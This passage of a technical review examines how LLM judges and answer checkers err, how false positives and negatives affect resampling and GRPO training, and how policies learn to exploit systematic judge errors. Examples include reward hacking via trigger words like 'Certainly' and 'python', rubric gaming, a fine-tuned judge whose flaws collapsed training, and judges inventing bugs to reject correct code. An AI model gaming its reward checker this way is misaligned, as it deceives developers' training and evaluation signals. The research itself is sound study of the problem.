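Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the judge's main objection. In 48.2%, the judge claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. A further 13.2% cited a supposed error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the judge thought the program needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% came from misreading the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

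Judges often correctly rejected a program but gave the wrong reason. With the longest prompt, the explanation named the right type of bug in 38% to 75% of correct rejections, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of the low false positive rates may therefore come from a general tendency to reject programs rather than from finding the actual bug.

The measured rates vary between studies and between runs. In Jin and Chen (2025), *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with the short prompt and 11.0% with the long one. In the 2026 study, it accepted about 74% with the short prompt and about 27% with the long one. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36% of these programs in one run of the long prompt and 46% in another. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs with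 the long prompt in both studies, but neither study supports a precise estimate of how often a model rejects correct code.

The 2025 study also tried two prompts that dropped the request for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. Under the first, the judge had to list the task's requirements and check each one. Under the second, it had to describe the required behaviour and the program's behaviour separately, then compare them. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with the second prompt. Each prompt led to higher acceptance than the short prompt in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the study contained no faulty programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the prompts may have made the judges more accurate or only more lenient.

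When the judge rejects a program and offers a fix, a filter in the 2026 study runs both versions. It overturns the rejection if the original passes the tests and the fix either behaves identically or breaks something. Across the five models, the filter cut the average false negative rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly raised the false positive rate for most of them. It relies on the benchmark's own tests, so it works best where a program could have graded the answer without a judge.

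### Why these results differ from the debate experiments

Both studies had models judge code, but they differed in almost every other way. One likely reason for the low false positive rates in the code-review study is that many of its faulty programs were correct programs with a bug inserted. Inserted bugs are probably easier to find than the mistakes in Elasky and colleagues' programs, which were a strong model's failed attempts to solve the problem. Such attempts have often already been fitted to the sample inputs.

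That can't explain why the reviewers rejected so many correct programs. Ambiguous task descriptions may be part of the reason. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference program may follow only one of several reasonable readings of its description, in which case a judge with another reading has some grounds to reject it. Such ambiguity inflated false positives in BigCodeBench, but here it inflates false negatives because the benchmark counts the reference program as correct by definition.

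Who wrote the correct programs may also matter. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges were biased against human-written code, possibly because it looks less natural to a language model than model-written code does. Models wrote all the programs in the debate experiments, while humans wrote HumanEval's reference programs. The same paper traced a few apparent false rejections to unreliable tests, which had passed wrong programs that the judge was right to reject.

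Finally, the judges in the debate experiments reasoned before giving a verdict and were instructed to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. Jin and Chen's judges had no such instruction. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so the contrast shows that the balance can reverse but not which difference causes the reversal.

### Demanding a counterexample can produce an invented one

Elasky and colleagues let a judge reject a program only if it could name an input on which the program failed. This rule should protect correct programs, but they found that the judge sometimes made up the failure.

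In one case, Qwen3.5-35B judged a correct solution to a problem called "Two Teams". The program stores a row as a linked list in which each entry records its neighbours, with −1 meaning no neighbour on that side. In Python, index −1 refers to the last element of a list. The judge argued that at the start of the row, the program would write to position −1 and corrupt the last entry. This never happens, because the line just above that write checks that the index is not −1.

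The judge then traced one of the sample inputs twice, getting 1121212 and then 1111122. The program prints 1121122, which is correct. The judge overruled the proposer and the critic, who had both described the program accurately.

Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in programs that the judge accepted after the critic's opening but rejected after the full debate. They suspected that the instructions encouraged the judge to construct false counterexamples. But invented bugs of this kind were rare. The extra speeches moved only 14 of the judge's 976 verdicts from acceptance to rejection, and some of those changes may have been right.

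Removing the instructions also had little effect in full debate, where the researchers had found the problem. Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose from 0.833 to 0.847, which could be chance. The larger gains came in the formats without a critic. In the answer-only format, as calculated earlier, fewer false rejections cannot explain the whole gain. Although the transcript is good evidence that a judge can invent a bug, it is weak evidence that the demand for a counterexample caused many false rejections.

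gpt-oss-20B did worse without these instructions, partly because software could read fewer of its verdicts. Its macro-F1 fell in all four formats, although the smallest drop could be due to chance. In full debate, the share of readable verdicts fell from over 99% to 87%.

In *SLMJury*, too, instructions affected some judges much more than others. A developer who finds that a judge is too strict or too lenient can try changing the prompt, but has to measure both error rates again for that judge.

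### Checkers that reject by default

A program that compares an answer with a key rejects anything that doesn't match under its rules, so its errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics such checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, so almost everything they accept is correct, but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, where correct answers vary more in wording, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

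El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, describe the two kinds of checker in the same way. Exact-match rules miss equivalent fractions and unfamiliar formatting, while persuasive phrases can lead a model judge to accept a wrong answer. (GRPO is a training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem.)

On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Replacing the checker with the judge would therefore have increased both false acceptances and false rejections on these problems.

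Small details of a rule-based checker can greatly change its error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

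A learned checker can be just as strict. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, a neural network trained to score maths answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found that it accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At those rates, false positives would outnumber false negatives only if fewer than about 5% of the answers were correct. (GRPO is the name of the group-based training method described in the first section.)

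The 2.0% probably makes this model look safer than it would be in use, because the researchers produced the wrong answers by artificially corrupting data. As with the inserted bugs, such errors may be easier to notice than those a model makes in a real attempt at the answer. This problem doesn't affect the 39.2%. A reward model also produces a score rather than a verdict, so its balance of errors depends on the score required to accept an answer.

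Test suites for code can err in either direction. Human-written suites often pass faulty programs because they cover too few cases. But Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair such suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. They conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

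## What each kind of error costs when errors are random

Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage in training than false negatives, because a false positive reinforces flawed reasoning while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer. This fits training that keeps only the accepted answers, but not GRPO, the group-based method introduced earlier, which pushes the policy away from any correct answer that the judge rejects.

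The harm from each kind of error is easiest to compare if errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, and each verdict is drawn independently. Real judges' errors aren't random, and a policy can learn which wrong answers they accept. But the random case shows how much harm each kind of error does before the policy learns this.

### When accepted answers become training data

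In the simplest kind of training on a judge's verdicts, a developer samples many answers, keeps those the judge accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. The model is therefore trained to imitate any wrong answers the judge accepts, while correct answers the judge rejects have no direct effect on the model because they never enter the training data.

The share of this training data that is correct is the judge's reward precision. With TPR, the true positive rate, standing for 1 − FNR, the formula from the first section is:

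Precision = p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR]

Dividing the correct part, p·TPR, by the wrong part, (1 − p)·FPR, gives a simpler rule:

Odds that an accepted answer is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The judge's acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / FPR. The next table applies this to the larger Qwen pairing, in which Qwen3.5-35B judged programs written by Qwen3.5-122B. The proposer solved about 74% of the problems. The last column shows what would happen with the same error rates if it solved only 10%.

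| What the judge read | FPR | TPR | Precision at p = 0.74 | Precision at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64% | 94% | 80% | 14% |
| Consultancy | 61% | 95% | 81% | 15% |
| Answer and critic's opening | 30% | 95% | 90% | 26% |
| Full debate | 33% | 95% | 89% | 24% |

At the proposer's actual success rate, moving from consultancy to debate cuts the share of wrong answers in the training data from 19% to 11%. If the success rate were 10%, three quarters of the training data would be wrong even with debate, because the proposer would give nine wrong answers for every correct one.

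The error rates would probably change on such hard problems. Judges rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues. If the debate judge did the same and its false positive rate stayed at 33%, its precision at p = 0.1 would drop from 24% to 15%, no better than consultancy.

False negatives lower the precision of the training data unless the false positive rate is zero, because each rejected correct answer leaves wrong answers with a larger share of the data. They also change which problems the model learns from. If they cluster on hard problems, the data will contain too few correct solutions to those problems, where they would help the model most.

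### Resampling until an answer passes

The difference between the two errors is greatest when a system uses the judge to choose an answer instead of to train a model. Suppose the system samples answers one at a time and submits the first one that the judge accepts. On each attempt, it accepts a correct answer with probability a = p·TPR and accepts any answer at all with probability s = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. With at most N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is:

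a + (1 − s)·a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)·a = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a / s, which is the judge's precision. The next table shows this for a problem that the proposer solves 10% of the time. The last two rows use the Qwen judge's error rates from above.

| Judge | 1 attempt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
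| Makes no errors | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, accepts no wrong ones | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with debate | 10% | 15% | 21% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with consultancy | 10% | 13% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The second judge makes many errors, but the system can overcome them by trying again. A false positive ends the search, so more attempts can't correct it. With consultancy, the system stops improving after about four attempts.

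False positives matter much less with only a few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares a real judge with one that rejects the same share of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, and proves that their success rates differ by at most the number of attempts times the false positive rate (N × FPR). If a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers, false positives can lower the success rate over five attempts by at most five percentage points. Small tests are therefore misleading, because a judge can look nearly perfect at five attempts and still have a low ceiling on the success rate it can reach with more.

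*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2026), which first appeared in 2024, uses the ceiling to argue that a weak model with unlimited attempts cannot always match a single attempt by a strong one. It also finds that the best number of attempts is often below ten. An extra attempt only matters on problems where the judge has accepted nothing so far, and these tend to be the hard ones, where precision is lowest. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile only when precision is above 50%, so beyond some point further attempts do more harm than good.

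A developer can raise the ceiling by making the judge stricter. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that score each answer, so the developer can set the score an answer needs to pass. A higher threshold lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). This raises precision if the FPR falls proportionally faster, but it also means more attempts are needed. The highest achievable precision depends on the ratio TPR / FPR at the strictest thresholds. By the odds rule above, reaching 90% precision on a problem with a 10% success rate requires a ratio of 81, while the Qwen judge's ratio with debate is about 2.9.

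Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit is the same if the system instead draws a fixed number of answers and submits the highest-scoring one. Results at low thresholds are almost no help in predicting this limit, because a judge's behaviour on answers it barely accepts doesn't determine its behaviour on those it scores highest. In their experiments on school maths, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally useful as judges when the system drew few answers, but a gap appeared as it drew more.

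### Why GRPO punishes a rejected correct answer

GRPO doesn't discard rejected answers. It gives every answer in a group an advantage:

Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong answers, and the judge wrongly rejects one correct answer. Three of the eight answers then have a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The rejected correct answer gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as the four wrong answers, so training makes it less likely. If the judge's only mistake had instead been to accept a wrong answer, that answer would have received an advantage of +0.77.

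The symmetry holds on average too. Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns FPR on average and a correct one earns J more, so a single formula covers both cases:

Expected reward = FPR + J·r*

If a fraction p of the group is correct, the expected group mean is FPR + J·p. Subtracting it removes the constant FPR and leaves:

Expected reward − expected group mean = J·(r* − p)

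With a perfect judge, J is 1 and the result is r* − p. Random errors shrink this signal to J times its size, as Gupta and Joshi also note. Raising either error rate by ten points lowers J by 0.1, so before the division by the standard deviation, both kinds of error weaken the signal equally, and swapping a judge's two error rates would leave it unchanged.

Single errors have the greatest effect when all the answers in a group deserve the same reward. If all eight are wrong and the judge rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the judge accepts one of them, the mean becomes 1/8 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each of the others gets −0.38. The mirror image is a group of eight correct answers in which the judge rejects one. That answer gets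 −2.65 and the rest get +0.38. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which makes the large values about 2.5.)

Groups of all wrong answers get mixed verdicts more often than groups of all correct answers, because judges usually have a higher false positive rate than false negative rate. With the Qwen judge's debate rates, 96% of groups with eight wrong answers would contain both accepted and rejected answers, compared with 34% of groups with eight correct answers. If the errors are random, the resulting updates favour no particular wrong answer and tend to cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to training.

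False negatives can also waste a group. If only one of eight answers is correct and the judge rejects it, all the rewards are zero and the policy misses the strongest training signal the group could have given. *TinyV* (2025) measured a similar effect with a rule-based maths checker. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, but when a language model reviewed the same answers, the figure was 35%. The checker's false negatives averaged about 20% of all answers during training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. The checker's errors weren't random, so the experiment supports the general point that false negatives harm training, but not the exact formula.

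### Training with randomly flipped verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the role of J in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight answers. They took the true verdicts from unit tests and flipped them at random at chosen error rates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

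| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results follow J closely. With J at 0.7, the model made 73% of the improvement it made with perfect verdicts, and with J at 0.3 it made 40% or 23%. When J was zero it barely improved, and when J was slightly negative it lost nearly all its ability.

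The two rows with J at 0.3 compare the errors directly. The model did better when the judge rejected 70% of correct answers than when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. The difference is 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems.

Rad and colleagues say that their theory supports this order, but the part they cite points the other way. It concerns the end of training, when few errors remain, and predicts that the policy's remaining errors shrink faster if there are no false negatives. A better explanation is the division by the standard deviation. In their theory, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is:

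J / √[q(1 − q)], where q = FPR + J·p

Here q is the fraction of answers the judge accepts. If most answers are wrong, a judge that makes only false negatives accepts very few. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it enlarges the signal. A judge that makes only false positives accepts most answers, and its standard deviation is larger.

For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the formula gives a gap of about 1.6 for the judge with false negatives and 0.7 for the judge with false positives. The formula assumes very large groups. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives 0.75 and 0.60, so the judge with false negatives still has the larger gap, but by much less. Above a success rate of 50%, false negatives become the more harmful error. The experiment by Rad and colleagues therefore provides evidence about a model that fails most of its problems, and its result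 may not carry over to a proposer that solves 74% of them.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, concluded the opposite, that false negatives harm training more than false positives. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths from GSM8K, with error rates between 0% and 50%. They base their conclusion partly on a curve fitted to the results of the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The curve peaks where the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones.

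But the fitted curve is almost symmetric. It predicts that accepting 30% of wrong answers would raise accuracy by 8.5 points, and that rejecting 30% of correct ones would raise it by 7.8 points. The second prediction contradicts the paper's statement that false negatives steadily reduce performance. For the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters), the fit predicts that false positives do more harm, lowering accuracy by about 6 points at a rate of 30%, compared with 2 points for false negatives. The standard deviation would produce such a reversal between the weaker and the stronger model. However, each setting had only one training run, so the results are weak evidence for any ranking of the two errors.

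A third experiment cannot settle the matter because it applied errors to whole groups of answers at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates. For each group, one random draw decided whether every passed test would count as failed, and another decided whether every failed test would count as passed. If only one of these happened, all the answers got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from that group. If both happened, the ranking of the answers was reversed.

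It makes no difference which error is more likely. With a false negative rate of a and a false positive rate of b, the advantages stay intact with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), reverse with probability ab and vanish otherwise. Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities. Plesner and colleagues therefore warn that their runs establish no general preference for precision over recall. Settings with the two rates swapped should have been equivalent, but their best scores differed by up to 2.6 points, which shows how much a single run can vary.

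### How much random error training can tolerate

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results in a randomly chosen share of groups. With perfect tests, the average score late in training was 89%. With 20% of groups reversed, it was within one point of that, and with 30% reversed, it was two points lower. Losses grew quickly after that, and at 40% the best score was eight points lower. The experiment had only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points.

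J doesn't fully determine the outcome, however. Reversing 10% of whole groups and reversing 10% of individual answers both give a J of 0.8, but the best score of Qwen3 8B fell by only about one point in the first case, from 90.0% to 89.1%, and by nearly four points in the second. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so correct groups can outweigh it. Errors in individual answers change how the answers in a group rank and, through the standard deviation, the size of every advantage in it. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

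The effect of random errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, which the theory of J does not predict, since J was still 0.4.

It is also unclear whether longer training makes up for random errors. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy with any judge whose J is positive, but takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Their runs were too short to confirm this. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the gap remained when they increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, and took this as evidence against the theory.

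The two results may be compatible. Sampling more answers per problem is different from training for more steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model, which Rad and colleagues did not do in their experiments. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that a smaller J lowers final accuracy, because training stops where the pull of the reward balances that of the penalty, and a smaller J weakens the reward's pull. A developer who knows both error rates can rescale the rewards to compensate, but this restores only the average signal and leaves the noise.

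### The same judge can slow training or cap it

The theory of J predicts that a policy can become almost perfect with an unreliable judge, whereas the ceiling on resampling limits accuracy to the judge's precision. Both are correct, because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when the judge evaluates the same wrong answer again.

Suppose the debate judge, which has a false positive rate of 33%, grades answers to a problem with a 10% success rate. If each verdict is independent, wrong answers earn an average reward of 0.33 and correct ones earn 0.95. Correct answers always have the higher average reward, so continued training moves the policy toward them.

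Now suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. A third of the wrong answers then get the full reward every time, just like the correct answers that the judge accepts, so training does not favor either group. Dorner and colleagues prove that if training finds the policy with the highest reward, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model approaches zero, the policy produces the accepted answers in their original proportions. Its accuracy then equals the judge's precision, as with resampling. In this example, accuracy would stop at 24% however long training continued.

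Real checkers are often closer to the second case. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear. An LLM judge can change its verdict if asked twice, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cautions that its repeated verdicts on one answer aren't independent. The limit of 24% also assumes that the policy keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. A policy that drifts toward the wrong accepted answers could lose accuracy without losing reward.

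## What happens when the model learns which wrong answers are accepted

If a judge's errors follow some feature of the answer, such as a phrase or a layout, the policy can learn to produce that feature, whereas it can't exploit random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a small model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. The model solved 85.6% of test problems when trained with a correct checker, but with the faulty checker it solved 64.3% for one chosen word and 0.6% for another.

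### Errors that a policy can trigger

If a judge's errors are random, its false positive and false negative rates stay the same throughout training. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on particular features of the question or the answer. When errors are systematic, both rates can change as the policy changes its answers. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

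A model can learn to use a phrase that the judge wrongly accepts even if the phrase is rare at first. Suppose a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one of a group of four wrong answers. As in the earlier example of a single false positive, GRPO gives that answer a large positive advantage, so training makes the phrase more likely. Training reinforces the phrase almost every time it appears, whereas random false positives favour no particular kind of wrong answer.

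How often the phrase appears at the start of training may matter little. In an invented example where each training step multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1, a phrase found in 5% of answers would be in half of them after about 31 steps and in 95% after about 62. A phrase that started at 0.5% would reach those levels only about 25 steps later. Real training is less regular, and a policy that never produces the phrase can't learn to use it.

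Systematic false negatives tend to become less frequent during training. If a judge rejects correct answers that have a certain feature, correct answers without it get more reward, and the policy learns to avoid that feature.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, and training with a correct checker greatly improves a model's score. Each model trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The checker had the right answers but also followed a planted rule that made it err.

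The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
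| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. After 500 steps, Qwen scored within half a point of its result with a correct checker under both formatting rules. OLMo came as close under one rule but finished nine points below its correct-checker result under the other.

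In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy gets no useful signal from those questions, whatever it writes.

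Training levelled off when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all answers earned the same reward and the policy had little to learn from. Training with "Certainly" also levelled off early. The plateau scores may overstate what the models learned, because Qwen could already solve 53.3% of the problems before training when its answers were sampled with less randomness. Some of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may reflect less random answers rather than better arithmetic.

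With "python", training collapsed, and the model's score fell from about 21% to 0.6%. The 85.6% is the final score of a separately trained model, not this model's score before the collapse.

### Why one word did more damage than the other

The policy learned a whole way of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. When its answers began with "Certainly", the policy still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output because it couldn't run the program. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

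Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take the advantage that each answer would have received from a correct checker, and average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain trigger t

Here A* is the advantage under correct rewards. C is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same problems, and negative if they are right less often.

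To test whether C predicts the outcome, they chose three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
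| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare at the start, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage were harmful only if they were common at the start. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common at the start. It disappeared from the answers, and the policy scored about the same as it did with a correct checker.

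Training probably removed the phrase indirectly. Similar answers that lacked the exact phrase were wrong more often than average, and as training made that style of answer rarer, the phrase disappeared too. Correct rewards don't reinforce a phrase that goes with wrong answers, but that can't fully explain the disappearance, because the planted rule gave full reward to every answer with the phrase, so those answers never had a negative advantage.

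### The starting error rate is a poor guide

OLMo reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but only 2% with one that accepted just the wrong answers containing "reason step by", which were about 13% of wrong answers at the start of training. The second checker started with the higher Youden's J, roughly 0.87 compared with 0.5 for the random checker. J was a good guide to training in the experiments with random errors because it stayed constant. With the second checker, the policy lowers J by producing the trigger phrase more often.

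Reducing the checker's errors can make the final results worse. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the final results were worse than when it accepted near misses in both directions, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the policy toward overestimating or underestimating.

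The outcome also depends on which model is being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so rewarding that word had no effect. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, which had only held back the two base models. A judge that seems safe when tested with one model could therefore still be exploited by another.

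The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. Correct answers still earned full reward every time, so their average reward was higher than the trigger's.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. However, every error followed a simple rule that the researchers chose, and the task was always arithmetic. Real judges have many weaknesses at once, and nobody knows all of them beforehand.

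### A more accurate maths judge that failed in training

Natural errors can have the same effect. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with several checkers. One used only rules to compare each answer with the key. The others also used a small language model to recheck any answer the rules rejected. One of these models was an ordinary reasoning model, and another was the same model fine-tuned to check answers.

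Fine-tuning improved the judge on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, raising its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. To check whether the improvement held during training, Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the policy's answers against the answer key. After about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell, and training collapsed.

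Grades from the rules alone and from the judge without fine-tuning both stayed close to GPT-4o's. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the best model trained with the rules scored 55.0, the best with the judge without fine-tuning 57.3, and the best with the fine-tuned judge 55.6. Here the rules' false negatives lowered the score by about two points, while the fine-tuned judge's false positives eventually ruined the run as the policy learned to exploit them. Most of that damage doesn't show in the 55.6, because that score comes from the run's best checkpoint.

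The ordinary judge may have avoided being exploited only by chance. In a separate test, it also accepted many wrong answers designed to fool judges. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find these weaknesses. If so, a stronger policy might exploit a judge that had seemed safe.

Gupta and Joshi describe other experiments in which policies collapsed onto responses that a judge accepted even though they had no real content. They also point out that the judge used to detect exploitation can be fooled. In one study, policies trained on judges that reason before answering learned outputs that also misled the stronger judge used for the final evaluation. So although a gap between two judges is good evidence of exploitation, finding no gap is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

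### Rubric judges

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and reward the policy for each criterion the judge marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and gpt-oss-120B as a strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel that had no influence on training.

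Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted the counts using the rubric's weights. The two error columns in the table show errors as a percentage of all verdicts on the untrained policy's answers, where an error is a verdict that differs from the panel's majority vote.

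| Subject and judge | False positives | False negatives | False positive share | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 60% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 60% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 4.4% | 82% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 2.4% | 70% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

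In medicine, both judges had the same false positive share before training, but the policy increasingly exploited only one of them. The share shows which kind of error a judge makes more often, but it doesn't show whether the policy can cause more of those errors.

The share of wrong credits can rise without exploitation, because the policy meets the criteria that are easy for it early in training, and more of the later credits will then be mistakes. Other results do suggest exploitation. The weak judge's rewards kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong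 credits under the weak medical judge, although each setting had only one training run.

The judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or made a related but different claim. Each kind of error made up about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, and the proportions barely changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered more of the errors the judges were already making, without finding a new kind.

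An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong medical judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The rewards for these answers are false positives only if "correct" means a good answer rather than one that merely meets the rubric.

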